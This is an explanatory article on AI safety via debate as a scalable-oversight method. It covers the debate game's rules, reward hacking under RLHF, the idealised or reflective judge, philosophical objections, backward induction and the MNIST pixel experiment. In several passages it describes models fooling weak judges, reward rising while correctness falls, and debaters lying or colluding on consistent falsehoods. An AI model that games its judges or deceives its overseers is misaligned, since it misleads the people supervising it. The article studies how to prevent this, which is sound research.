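# AI Safety via Debate as an Approximation of an Idealised Judge

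## The debate game and the problem it addresses

AI safety via debate is a method for training artificial intelligence systems by having two of them, called debaters, argue before a judge. The debaters answer the same question and then dispute each other's answers. The judge, usually a person who knows less than the debaters, picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three worked at OpenAI. They thought of it while trying to understand iterated amplification, a related proposal in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones for an AI system to answer.

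The proposal is part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. It addresses a weakness in how developers use human judgement to train these systems.

### Human judgement as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and developers reward the attempts that go well. The rules of chess define success, but nobody can write down such a rule for a helpful answer or a fair summary, so developers ask people to judge. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and say which is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward predictor, to estimate how a person would rate a new output. The main system then makes a very large number of attempts, and training reinforces whatever the predictor scores highly. Irving and his co-founders at Resolution, an alignment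 nonprofit, call RLHF "today's primary alignment technique" in their launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)* (2026).

A major advantage of RLHF is that people can give feedback on tasks they can't do themselves. Irving and colleagues use the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. Few people could steer the robot's joints through the movement, but anyone can see whether it landed. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said that he is bad at gymnastics but can still tell when someone else has done a graceful flip.

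In some tasks, a poor result can look like a good one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Its instructions name a question and perhaps some data. The agent must make many decisions that could reasonably have gone otherwise, and follow rules that nobody thought to mention. For example, it must not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then write up the most surprising one. A paper produced that way may read very well, and even an expert would find it hard to grade, because the fault lies in what the agent did before it started writing.

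Irving and Askell discuss why people give wrong answers to such questions in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). People have biases, and they tend to answer quickly and by instinct. They may lack the expertise, and some questions need expertise from more fields than any one person knows. Other questions, such as how to design the best transit system for a city, take more working out than a person can do. The correct answer can also depend on the customs of a community, which its members may follow without being able to report them accurately. In all these cases, Irving and Askell think a right answer exists even though the person can't give it on request.

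If these errors were random, more feedback would average them out. Systematic errors are worse, because a system rewarded for pleasing a judge learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller and weaker model judging its solutions. They kept the correct answers out of the training, so the reward depended only on the judge's opinion. On problems outside the training set, the share of correct solutions peaked at about 73 per cent and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Kenton and colleagues expect the same thing to happen with human judges when a system becomes slightly better than people at the task.

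OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate*, suggests one remedy, which is to ask the AI system itself, or a separate one, to point out flaws in any action the first system proposes. But a person who cannot judge an answer may not be able to judge a criticism of it either. The criticism could be misleading, and so could a reply that points this out. Irving and colleagues extended this exchange into a debate that continues until the judge has enough information to decide.

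### The rules of the game

The simplest version of the game has five rules.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

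Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge, in ordinary language, that the winner is the debater "who said the most useful true thing." They also advise the judge to punish a debater for misleading statements that its opponent exposes, even if the original question then stays open. The judge should reward a debater for saying that the question is too hard to answer, but only if the debater can defend that claim against an opponent who disagrees. Otherwise a debater could plead ignorance every time. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, however many the opponent has made, whereas in competitive debating between people a speaker loses marks for leaving any argument unanswered.

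Each debater picks its own answer instead of being assigned a side, unlike a lawyer, who has to argue for the client. If its opponent has already given the right answer, a debater can agree. Irving and Askell would allow the judge to declare a tie. They expect ties to be common between strong debaters if honesty is the winning strategy, since a debater that disputes a true statement would then lose.

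Experiments often require one debater to lie, although the game as proposed does not. For example, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave one debater a true statement to defend and the other a false one. Irving and colleagues did something similar in their first experiment because it makes a good test. If an honest debater, meaning one that defends the correct answer with claims it believes, can beat any liar, then a system trained only to win should end up honest.

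The debates are needed only during training. Afterwards the game can stop at rule 2, so a user asks a question and gets an answer without an argument or a judge. The idea is that a system whose answers were repeatedly attacked in training will have learned to give answers that survive attack. Developers could still run debates after training to strengthen an answer.

Several practical additions extend the game to more tasks. People are too slow to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues would train a reward predictor to imitate the judge, as in RLHF, and occasionally check it against human judgments of the same debates. If the system has to act in the world, each action gets its own debate. If the question involves more material than a person can take in, such as an enormous image or the whole internet, the debaters show the judge small pieces of it. These pieces must be genuine, because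 two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026, only one debater states an answer. It writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the other debater criticises the solution in no more than 150 words. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether the solution's final answer is correct. The first debater's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest, so the two are still opposed. If six of the eight votes favour the first debater, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

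### Self-play and equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. (The rewards of 0.75 and 0.25 add up to one rather than zero, but this makes no difference to strategy.) The two debaters therefore have nothing to gain by cooperating, and each has a reason to expose the other's lies. The proposal relies on this. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea. Nobody can define honesty well enough in advance for a training process to measure it, and two debaters with a shared reward could agree on a consistent set of lies.

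The debaters learn by self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 also learned this way. At the start both players act almost at random, and either can improve by playing slightly less badly. As one improves, so does its opponent, so the difficulty rises at about the right pace. Self-play also keeps the debaters evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute.

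Ideally, such training ends in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random with equal probability. In a game like Go, where players take turns and can see everything, the equilibrium is optimal play, meaning each side makes the moves that give it the best chance against the best possible opponent. Irving and colleagues prefer the more general term "Nash equilibrium" because both sides speak at once in some versions of debate, and because a system with limited capacity may play as if part of the game were hidden.

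### The comparison with Go

"AI Safety via Debate" takes its main reason for thinking that a weak judge could supervise strong players from Go. Suppose that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi by self-play, recommends a move. A novice can't tell whether the move is good, and neither can anyone else who isn't roughly as strong as AlphaZero. But the novice can ask a second copy of the program for the best reply, then ask the first copy to answer that, and continue until the game is over. The novice then only needs to know the rules to count the final score. If both copies played well, the result is evidence about the original move, which the novice can get without understanding any of the moves.

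The players also save the novice a lot of work. Strong players ignore most legal moves because they can see that those moves won't help. Irving said in the 2019 interview that debaters should skip weak arguments in the same way. The judge would then see only the part of the dispute that the answer depends on.

Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as an instance of debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. The comparison is weakest here, because the rules of Go have no biases and no player can improve its score through persuasion. In a debate, a person has to assess the final statement and may get it wrong. The comparison therefore supports debate only to the extent that a judge can assess that statement about as reliably as a novice can count points on a Go board.

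### The central claim and what rests on it

The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They write that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical matter. If it is false, the method could do harm, because training would reward whichever debater deceives the judge more skilfully. They admit that training a very capable system to be convincing "sounds dangerous", but answer that ordinary reinforcement learning already produces systems that fool their reward functions.

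Irving illustrated how debate might expose a lie by describing two people who knew quantum computing debating before a judge who did not. The question was whether a quantum computer can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A debater who lied about the definition of a term would lose at once, because the opponent could point the judge to Wikipedia. A more careful liar might only assert that quantum computers can do it, and the opponent would then ask for the algorithm. None is known, so the liar must either admit to having none, which looks bad, or make one up. An invented algorithm contains a mistake, and the opponent can question the details until they narrow the mistake down to a piece of algebra that the judge can check. The example is favourable because it assumes an opponent who can find the mistake and a judge who can follow the search.

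Three further hopes depend on the central claim. One is that at every Nash equilibrium of the game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and look for details or counterarguments that the other has missed. This is much stronger than the central claim, because lying could be harder than refuting a lie and still sometimes help a debater win.

Irving and colleagues also hope that training can find these equilibria, at least approximately, and stay near them. They warn that two debaters who have learned to be honest might gradually forget how to answer lies, since neither tells any, and that one could then start lying again and win. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that most theoretical work has passed over the question of whether training can succeed. A proof that the honest side has a winning strategy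 doesn't show that any learner will discover it. Irving and his co-founders wrote in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that debate is "useless" if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them.

The remaining hope is that debaters at equilibrium will be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures. This matters because developers under competitive pressure may not adopt a method that leaves them with a weaker product. Debate helps by placing no restriction on how a system is built, but OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that debaters need more computation than systems trained to answer directly. The announcement also says that debate only supplies a training signal for complicated goals, and that developers would need other techniques to keep a system reliable on inputs unlike those in its training.

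Researchers now study debate at Google DeepMind, several universities and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Konstantinos Voudouris, a researcher at the institute, presented findings on biased judges at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*. Irving, who announced his departure from the institute in *Reflections on AISI*, now heads Resolution, whose research areas include debate. Resolution reported up to $160 million in funding in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

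In debate, the training signal comes from a judge who does not know the answer. The judge has limited time and some biases, and sees only one of the many exchanges the debaters could have had. The verdict may therefore reflect only which debater the judge happened to find more convincing. Defenders of debate hope that, under optimal play, the verdict matches the reflective verdict, which is the answer the same judge would give with all the relevant information, unlimited time and their biases pointed out to them.

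## What "the verdict the judge would give on reflection" means

The idea behind the reflective verdict comes from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Irving and Askell imagine a person with all the knowledge in the world. They suggest that alignment could be defined as the answer this person would give after unhurried thought and with help avoiding their biases. They present debate as an algorithm meant to approximate that answer.

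The idealised judge is the imagined person who gives the reflective verdict. This person is the actual judge, with the same concerns and tastes, after gaining the knowledge, time and help with biases. No debate can produce such a person. At most, a debate can lead the actual judge to the same answer.

### Four things a debate might track

In an example from Irving and colleagues, a person asks where to go on holiday, and one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. With a few additions, the example separates four things that a debate's result might match.

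The simplest reading is the judge's present opinion. Suppose the judge is choosing between a holiday in Alaska and one in Bali, and first picks Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge switches to Alaska. The second debater answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back. Because opinions move like this, Irving and colleagues end the debate when one debater can't think of another statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide. If every new statement still swings the judge at the end of a debate, they consider the method not to be working. Experimenters can check for this by asking the judge's opinion during the debate.

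A debate might instead match the opinion the judge would hold after reading the whole argument tree, meaning every relevant argument and every reply. For the holiday, the tree also covers the price of the flight, jet lag and a business call at an awkward hour. Suppose it includes a story about a plane crash on the way to Bali, and a reply showing that the risk is tiny. The judge understands both but can't stop thinking about the crash, and chooses Alaska because the flight is shorter.

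The reflective verdict may differ again. If someone helps the judge see that they are giving one vivid story more weight than the figures, the judge might set the story aside and choose Bali.

Finally, the verdict the judge would give on reflection can differ from the truth about which trip would go better. Suppose a volcano erupts on the day of departure and closes the airport in Bali, so that Alaska would have been the better choice. The idealised judge need not have foreseen this, so choosing Bali could still have been entirely reasonable. Irving and Askell write that even their ideal leaves some uncertainty about the future.

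In this story the judge's first impression agrees with the reflective verdict, but only by luck. On many factual questions, the reflective verdict is much closer to the truth. A judge with unlimited time could check every line of a mathematical proof, and would then be right about whether it is valid. Researchers can therefore test debate on questions with known answers, using those answers as a stand-in for the reflective verdict. They have no such stand-in for questions about what to value.

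### Rawls's reflective equilibrium and full information

Irving and Askell write that philosophers call their target "reflective equilibrium". John Rawls, the political philosopher who made the term famous, meant something rather different by it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls's method starts from considered judgements, which are the moral judgements a person makes when reasonably well informed, calm and with nothing to gain from the outcome. The person looks for general principles that fit and explain these judgements, and revises one or the other when they conflict. For example, someone who likes the principle that we should always do whatever produces the most happiness may notice that it would allow a sheriff to frame an innocent man to prevent a riot. They can drop the principle, amend it, or give up their judgement that framing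 him is wrong. They reach equilibrium when their principles and judgements agree.

In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person makes only minor corrections to the judgements they began with. Rawls preferred the wide version, in which they also consider rival principles and the arguments for them, and may change their mind completely. Ideally they would consider every plausible principle and every argument, though Rawls doubted that anyone could do this.

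Rawls was concerned with how well a person's beliefs fit together, whereas Irving and Askell are concerned with the conditions under which the person answers. Someone could bring their principles and judgements into perfect agreement while still being ignorant of a great deal. Irving came closer to Rawls in his interview with the Future of Life Institute, where he described the target as the conclusion, free of inconsistencies, that a person would reach after considering every nuance and counterargument. But he and Askell also apply the idea well beyond Rawls's moral and political questions, for instance to whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice.

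Two other theories are closer to what they describe. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them all vividly, is consistent, and has no personal stake or special attachments, but is otherwise a normal person. In 1986 Peter Railton gave a related account of what is good for a person. Roughly, it is what that person would want their actual self to want if they were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without mistakes. Philosophers call theories like Railton's full-information accounts.

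The reflective verdict resembles Railton's theory more than Firth's, because it begins with a particular judge and keeps that judge's concerns. Railton's reference to the actual self also makes clear that the idealised judge has to answer for the actual judge's situation, not its own. If the actual judge were travelling to Bali, they might need a phrase book, even though an idealised judge who knew everything would already speak Indonesian.

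### Objections to the fully informed judge

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. The essayist Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*. To say which life would be best for someone, an adviser would have to compare all the lives that person could lead. Some experiences contain information that nobody can get second-hand, so the adviser would have to live those lives rather than just read about them.

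If the adviser experiences the lives one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives affect how it experiences the later ones. For example, someone who has already lived as a film star can't experience village life as a person who has never left the village does. The verdict could therefore depend on the order of the lives. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next, it judges each one from the inside, and these judgements may conflict, with no obvious way to decide between them.

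Connie Rosati raised related problems in a 1995 paper, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. One of her examples is a person who freely tells friends about their faults. To understand how much this hurts them, a fully informed adviser would need empathy the person may lack. The adviser would then recommend more tact, but it isn't clear why the person should care. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would want it.

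Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. An adviser might have to choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity, and fully appreciating either one requires being a certain sort of person. To appreciate both, the adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other that it would have no personality of its own left with which to prefer one.

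Several replies weaken these objections by asking less of the adviser. Norlin argues that Rosati's case works only against accounts on which the adviser knows everything there is to know. Rosati might accept a standard based on everything the person is capable of knowing. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) responds to her worry about authority by counting a person's ideals about who to be among their motivations. Gwern objects that Sobel requires an adviser who never makes mistakes, a standard that an agent following any other moral theory would also fail. A commenter on Gwern's essay suggests that if informed versions of a person prefer different lives, those lives may be incomparable.

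Irving and Askell imagine a judge with all the knowledge in the world, so the objections apply to their wording. But all the relevant knowledge would be enough for most debates. A judge can decide whether a surgeon was negligent, for example, without having lived as several different kinds of person. The objections are more serious for questions about how to live or what sort of society to build, because learning about the options might change what the judge cares about.

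The problem of order also arises on a smaller scale. Rawls accepted that one person might reach different equilibria depending on the course their reflection took. In a 2015 study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order and framing of moral cases influenced professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect. Defenders of Rawls's method reply that people who know about such effects can compensate for them. Irving and Askell could say the same, since their idealised judge hears about every bias. But a judge could learn that the order of two cases affected their answer without learning which order led to the better answer.

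### Whether people have a rational core

Irving and Askell themselves quote the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that a human being is a perfectly rational agent inside an "error-prone psychological shell". They add that moral judgement draws on many areas of the brain, and that reasoning plays only a limited part in it. Talk of removing a judge's limitations suggests that there is a rational agent underneath them, but if Sugden is right, removing the biases might not leave any definite set of preferences.

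The holiday example has this problem. It treated the judge's fear after the crash story as a bias, but many hours of dread are unpleasant however safe the plane is, so the judge could reasonably count the dread as a reason not to go to Bali. Irving and Askell's definition doesn't settle whether to remove the fear or respect it. Asking the actual judge may not help, because a bias could affect that answer too. Asking the idealised judge would be circular, since we don't know who the idealised judge is until we have decided what to remove.

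Irving and Askell accept that reflective equilibrium may have no clear meaning for real people, whose values they don't expect to be philosophically consistent. They argue that debate doesn't require such consistency, since two debaters can still try to convince a person who relies on intuition, emotion and rules of thumb. They admit that debate may not work well under these conditions, but they see some hope if systems can recognise uncertainty and decline to act.

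This reply gives a reason to hold debates but no standard for assessing their results. If a judge has no reflective verdict on a question, no debate can match it, however well both sides argue. The hope that debate will match the reflective verdict therefore makes sense only for questions where different reasonable ways of informing and correcting the judge would lead to roughly the same answer. Nobody knows how many important questions are like this.

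Sometimes, though, we can be confident about one feature of a reflective verdict without knowing the rest. Irving and Askell discuss an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, some with white-sounding names and others with African American-sounding names. The name changed the chance of a reply even when the résumés were otherwise identical. We may not know whether a given applicant deserves an interview, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't affect the decision. Researchers could therefore run debates about such pairs of résumés and see whether the gap between the two groups of names shrinks. This would test debate on a question of value without requiring researchers to know the right decision for each applicant.

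### Questions of value

We want an informed and unbiased judge for a factual question because such a judge is more likely to answer it correctly. The philosopher David Enoch illustrated this reasoning with a watch, in a 2005 paper that Gwern quotes. We make sure the battery is charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show the right time. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and there would be no reason to charge the battery. Enoch used the comparison against philosophers who think that our idealised attitudes make things valuable. He asked why we should idealise those attitudes if there is no independent truth for them to match.

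Irving and Askell want AI systems to identify what people consider good after suitable reflection. They leave open whether anything is good in a more objective sense, but say that we cannot yet train AI systems to target that. On questions of value, they therefore use the reflective verdict as the standard, rather than as evidence of some further fact.

There is still a reason to inform the judge. People's preferences are about particular options, and someone who misunderstands an option hasn't yet formed a preference about the real one. A person may want to go to Bali because they expect a complete break from work, then lose interest when they learn about the business call. This reason is less helpful for deciding which emotions count as biases.

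Another difficulty is whose reflection should count. Irving and Askell mostly discuss a single person, because they think this case is hard enough already. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving compared two ways of including more people. One is to work out what each person would think on reflection and then take a vote. The other is to hold a debate in front of many people and let them vote on who won.

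Irving sees problems with both idealising each person separately and voting on debates. Idealising the wrong person could be disastrous, because reflection may not lead everyone to good conclusions. Voting on debates can produce contradictions even when every voter is consistent. Suppose three people are deciding whether to approve a drug, and all agree that they should approve it only if it is both effective and safe.

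| | Is it effective? | Is it safe? | Should we approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second voter | Yes | No | No |
| Third voter | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts that the drug is effective and a majority accepts that it is safe, but a majority also votes against approving it. A debater could win the first two points before this panel and still lose the conclusion that follows from them. Letting the voters reflect first might not help, because three people could still vote this way after each had reflected perfectly. Irving suspects the solution is some mixture of the two approaches, but said he didn't know what it would look like.

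Irving and Askell expect some moral disagreements between individuals and between cultures to survive any amount of reflection. Philosophers who use Rawls's method face the same prospect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and moral theories support the same political principles for different reasons. Irving and Askell similarly propose that when people are divided, an AI system can look for an action that is reasonable whichever side is right. If there isn't one, it can do nothing and leave the matter to further human deliberation.

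Debate can provide this fallback only if a debater can win by arguing that the question has no clear answer. In the holiday case, Irving and colleagues imagine a debater who claims that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat this claim, the opponent must name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets or makes hard to compare. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might not notice if debaters confidently answered a question they should have left open.

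Doing nothing is also not always safe. Irving and Askell give the example of a driver whose brakes fail and who must quickly steer left or right around an obstacle. They believe that humanity's long-term choices, by contrast, can wait. In the interview, Irving called this "a very strong assumption about the world", though he thinks it is true. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, replied that it holds only if people coordinate and nobody has an incentive to go ahead alone. Perry's point is serious because Irving and Askell defend inaction partly on the grounds that it leaves us where we would be without any powerful AI system. Once several developers have such systems, one system's inaction doesn't stop the others from acting.

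Even so, Irving would sometimes rather delay a decision than accept the result of reflection. He said he wouldn't trust reflective equilibrium if it led people to lock in their present values permanently on the grounds that those values were so good. He hopes debate would instead lead to the conclusion that such a decision is too dangerous to make yet, which relies on the judge being both cautious and well informed.

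### Consulting actual people

Irving also compared his target to coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed in 2004. Yudkowsky imagined a powerful AI system that would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up closer together. The system would act where those wishes agreed.

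Yudkowsky's proposal depends on that prediction, but debate does not require anyone to predict what the idealised judge would think. The debaters predict what will persuade the actual judge, a person who reads the exchange and gives a verdict. Even when developers train a model to imitate the judge, they train it on real verdicts. The idealised judge is only a standard for deciding whether the method has worked. This makes debate easier to check, because researchers can read the transcripts and question the judges, but the verdict always comes from someone with ordinary limits.

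Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, had tried in earlier blog posts to define long reflection in terms of shorter tasks. He described a person's "considered judgment" about a question as the answer they would reach after spending a few days on it with the help of an oracle. The oracle answers any other question with the person's considered judgment about it, which they would reach by the same process. This definition replaces one impossibly long reflection with many short ones, each similar to something a real person could do.

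Iterated amplification turns this idea into a training method, and Irving presented debate as a variant of it. He pointed out in the Future of Life Institute interview that no single person can think for an extremely long time, so researchers need a procedure that defines the result of such thinking and can be run on a computer. He thinks debate has an advantage in handling bias. In amplification, people who break a question about a job applicant into smaller questions may never think to ask whether the applicant's name is influencing them. In debate, a debater who would gain from raising the issue can do so.

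For debate to reach the reflective verdict in this way, the actual judge must be able to follow the reasons that would persuade the idealised one. Irving expects this to be possible in general, because there is "not going to be magic in decision making" and someone with a better way to decide should be able to explain it to him. But Irving and colleagues acknowledge that good arguments may someday depend on concepts or methods of reasoning that no human judge understands. A debater could use such a method only after convincing the judge that it is sound, and they accept that this might be impossible. In that case the actual judge and the idealised judge could disagree even if both debaters played perfectly.

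## The argument from optimal play to the reflective verdict

A debate leaves out most of the relevant arguments, so the judge's decision can match the reflective verdict only if the few arguments made lead to the same result as all of them would. At several points in their paper, Irving and colleagues give reasons to expect this. Together, these reasons form an argument with three premises.

1. A tree of arguments and replies determines the reflective verdict, and every branch ends in a claim that the judge can settle unaided.
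2. On this tree, the debater with the right answer always has a reply that leads to a win, whatever the opponent says.
3. Both debaters play optimally.

If all this is true, the single path the debaters follow leads to the verdict on the whole tree, which is the reflective verdict.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah stated the premise about the tree more exactly in a discussion under Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. The premise requires that any question with a correct answer can be broken into smaller questions, and those into smaller ones still, until a person can check every answer at the bottom. The person must also be able to check each higher step, assuming the answers below it are right, and must never approve a wrong answer on the basis of right ones. The person doesn't have to find this breakdown, because the debaters do that. Iterated amplification makes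 a stronger assumption because it requires a person to come up with the smaller questions.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives an everyday version of the premise about winning replies, that the side in the right will generally have more and better arguments. But "generally" is too weak here, because the argument requires a winning reply every time. Li and colleagues prove nearly this strong a guarantee for their own version of debate. If a claim is correct, its defender can always win by honestly breaking it down, and if it is incorrect, an honest opponent wins with overwhelming probability.

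The step from one path to the whole tree relies on a standard result about zero-sum games. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, point out that a player's expected payoff, called the game's value, is the same in every equilibrium. A game between optimal players therefore reveals that value. Whether the value agrees with the reflective verdict depends on the judge and the tree.

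### The holiday debate solved backwards

The debate about Alaska and Bali is small enough to work through. The table starts after the first debater has proposed Alaska and the second has proposed Bali, and the first speaks next. Most of the statements come from Irving and colleagues or from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*.

| First debater | Second debater | First debater | Second debater | Judge chooses |
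|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your passport won't arrive in time | Expedited service takes two weeks | Resigns | | Bali |
| Your passport won't arrive in time | Bali has nicer beaches | Nothing to add | | Alaska |
| Bali is too hot | You prefer too hot to too cold | Alaska is warm in summer | It's January | Bali |
| Bali is too hot | You prefer too hot to too cold | Alaska is warm in summer | Bali has nicer beaches | Alaska |

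To solve the tree, we start at the end. In the exchange about heat, the second debater speaks last and can win by mentioning January or lose by mentioning the beaches. It will mention January, so raising the heat leads to Bali. The passport objection also leads to Bali, because the second debater will answer it with expedited service. The first debater can only choose between two objections that fail. The value of the tree is therefore Bali, even though half the exchanges in the table end with the judge choosing Alaska.

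Game theorists call this backward induction. The value at the end of a branch is the judge's choice there. The value at any earlier point is the best result the debater about to speak can secure from there.

The same reasoning applies one step earlier, to the opening answers. A first debater that foresees all this will propose Bali rather than Alaska, or somewhere better still if there is one. Irving and colleagues point out that if the judge can reliably compare any two destinations, a debate of two statements is enough to find the best one. If the first debater names anything else, the second names a better place and wins.

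Suppose the judge hears only about the passport, and not about the heat, or about jet lag and the length of the flight, which Irving and Askell include in a larger version of the tree. If the first debater is strong, the judge can still infer that none of these other objections would have defeated Bali, because the debater would have raised it instead.

### Why one path can stand for the whole tree

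Debates can be short because each one only has to cover a single branch of the argument. If the debaters had ten possible replies at every turn, a debate of six statements would be one of a million possible debates. Irving and colleagues argue that long arguments are usually long because they cover many branches. Debate can also shorten a long chain of reasoning. One debater states what the first half of the chain establishes, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. Repeating this about ten times reduces a chain of a thousand steps to a single step.

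The argument also explains why a debater that switches answers loses. Suppose the first debater responds to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Irving and colleagues would give the win to the second debater, because Bali was a sufficient rebuttal to Alaska. An optimal debater would have considered Hawaii before it said Alaska, and if Hawaii was the best answer it should have started there. This rule would be harsh in ordinary conversation, where people often learn from each other and change their minds.

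*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a protocol without this restriction. Two systems begin with different answers, and either may change its answer before the judge sees the transcript. The protocol may suit systems that make honest mistakes. However, the judge can no longer treat a change of answer as a defeat, so the reasoning from optimal play doesn't carry over directly.

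Similarly, a debater needs to expose only one flaw. If a conclusion depends on all its supporting claims, the opponent can attack the weakest and ignore the rest. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with people at OpenAI, described this on the podcast AXRP. One debater has a tree of supporting claims in mind, and the other searches it for a flawed claim at the end of a branch. If a capable opponent picks a claim and the judge finds nothing wrong with it, the judge can be confident about the others too.

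A correct answer can lose under this rule. If a debater proposes Bali and defends it with a false claim about passports, the debater loses even if Bali is the best choice. Optimal debaters avoid this mistake because a sound defence is available, but a weaker debater's defeat may show only that its defence was bad. The rule also works less well when a conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence and doesn't need any particular one. For these cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

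### A test with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only four or six of its pixels. The whole image represents full information, and the true digit represents the reflective verdict. This is the cleanest test of the argument because the researchers knew the right answer and could search the possible debates by computer.

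The judge was a neural network. Before the debates, the researchers trained one version to recognise digits from six randomly chosen nonblack pixels and another from four. They didn't train either version alongside the debaters, because that would have required giving it the right answers, and debate is meant to work without them. With random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits correctly from six pixels and 48.2 per cent from four.

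In each debate, one debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels. They could pick pixels that would mislead the judge, but they could not falsify them. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the image shows a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 would also have. The honest debater answers with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none.

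The debaters chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, without learning to play. This method tries out many continuations of a game and favours moves that lead to good results. Each debater tried 10,000 continuations before every move and could consult the judge during the search. This brought their play fairly close to optimal, so the experiment mainly tests whether the honest debater has moves that win.

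The researchers also made the test hard for the honest debater. They ran separate games for all nine possible lies about each image and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. They averaged three games for each lie to reduce the chance that the liar would win through luck in the search. The table shows how often the judge reached the right answer.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
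|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A committed liar must name its false digit at the start and stick to it. An uncommitted liar wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit, so it can wait to see which digits the honest debater's pixels fail to rule out, and then steer the judge towards one of those. In a six-pixel debate against an uncommitted liar, the honest debater has only three pixels to rule out nine wrong digits. Against a committed liar, it can use all three to distinguish the true digit from one other, such as a 5 from a 6.

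The results without commitment are more comparable to the random-pixel results, because in both cases the judge chooses among all ten digits. With four pixels, debate without commitment raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, and commitment added another 25.5. With six pixels, the gains were 15 and 14.5 points. Commitment therefore accounted for much of the improvement, partly because it left the judge only two digits to compare.

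Commitment should matter in spoken debates too. Kovařík and Carey imagine two debaters arguing over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat. One says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. Each claim limits what its speaker can say next. Kovařík and Carey think such commitments are probably critical to debate's success, because a debater who describes what is really there should find it easier to stay consistent.

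Even when committed, the liar still won on 11.1 per cent of the images with six pixels. Both debaters searched thoroughly, so the honest debater probably lost many of these debates because it had no winning line. The liar succeeded most often by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this may be because debaters were not allowed to reveal black pixels. An honest debater could not show the judge an empty space where an 8 would have a stroke. So whether the honest debater has a winning reply can depend on what evidence the rules allow, as well as on the truth.

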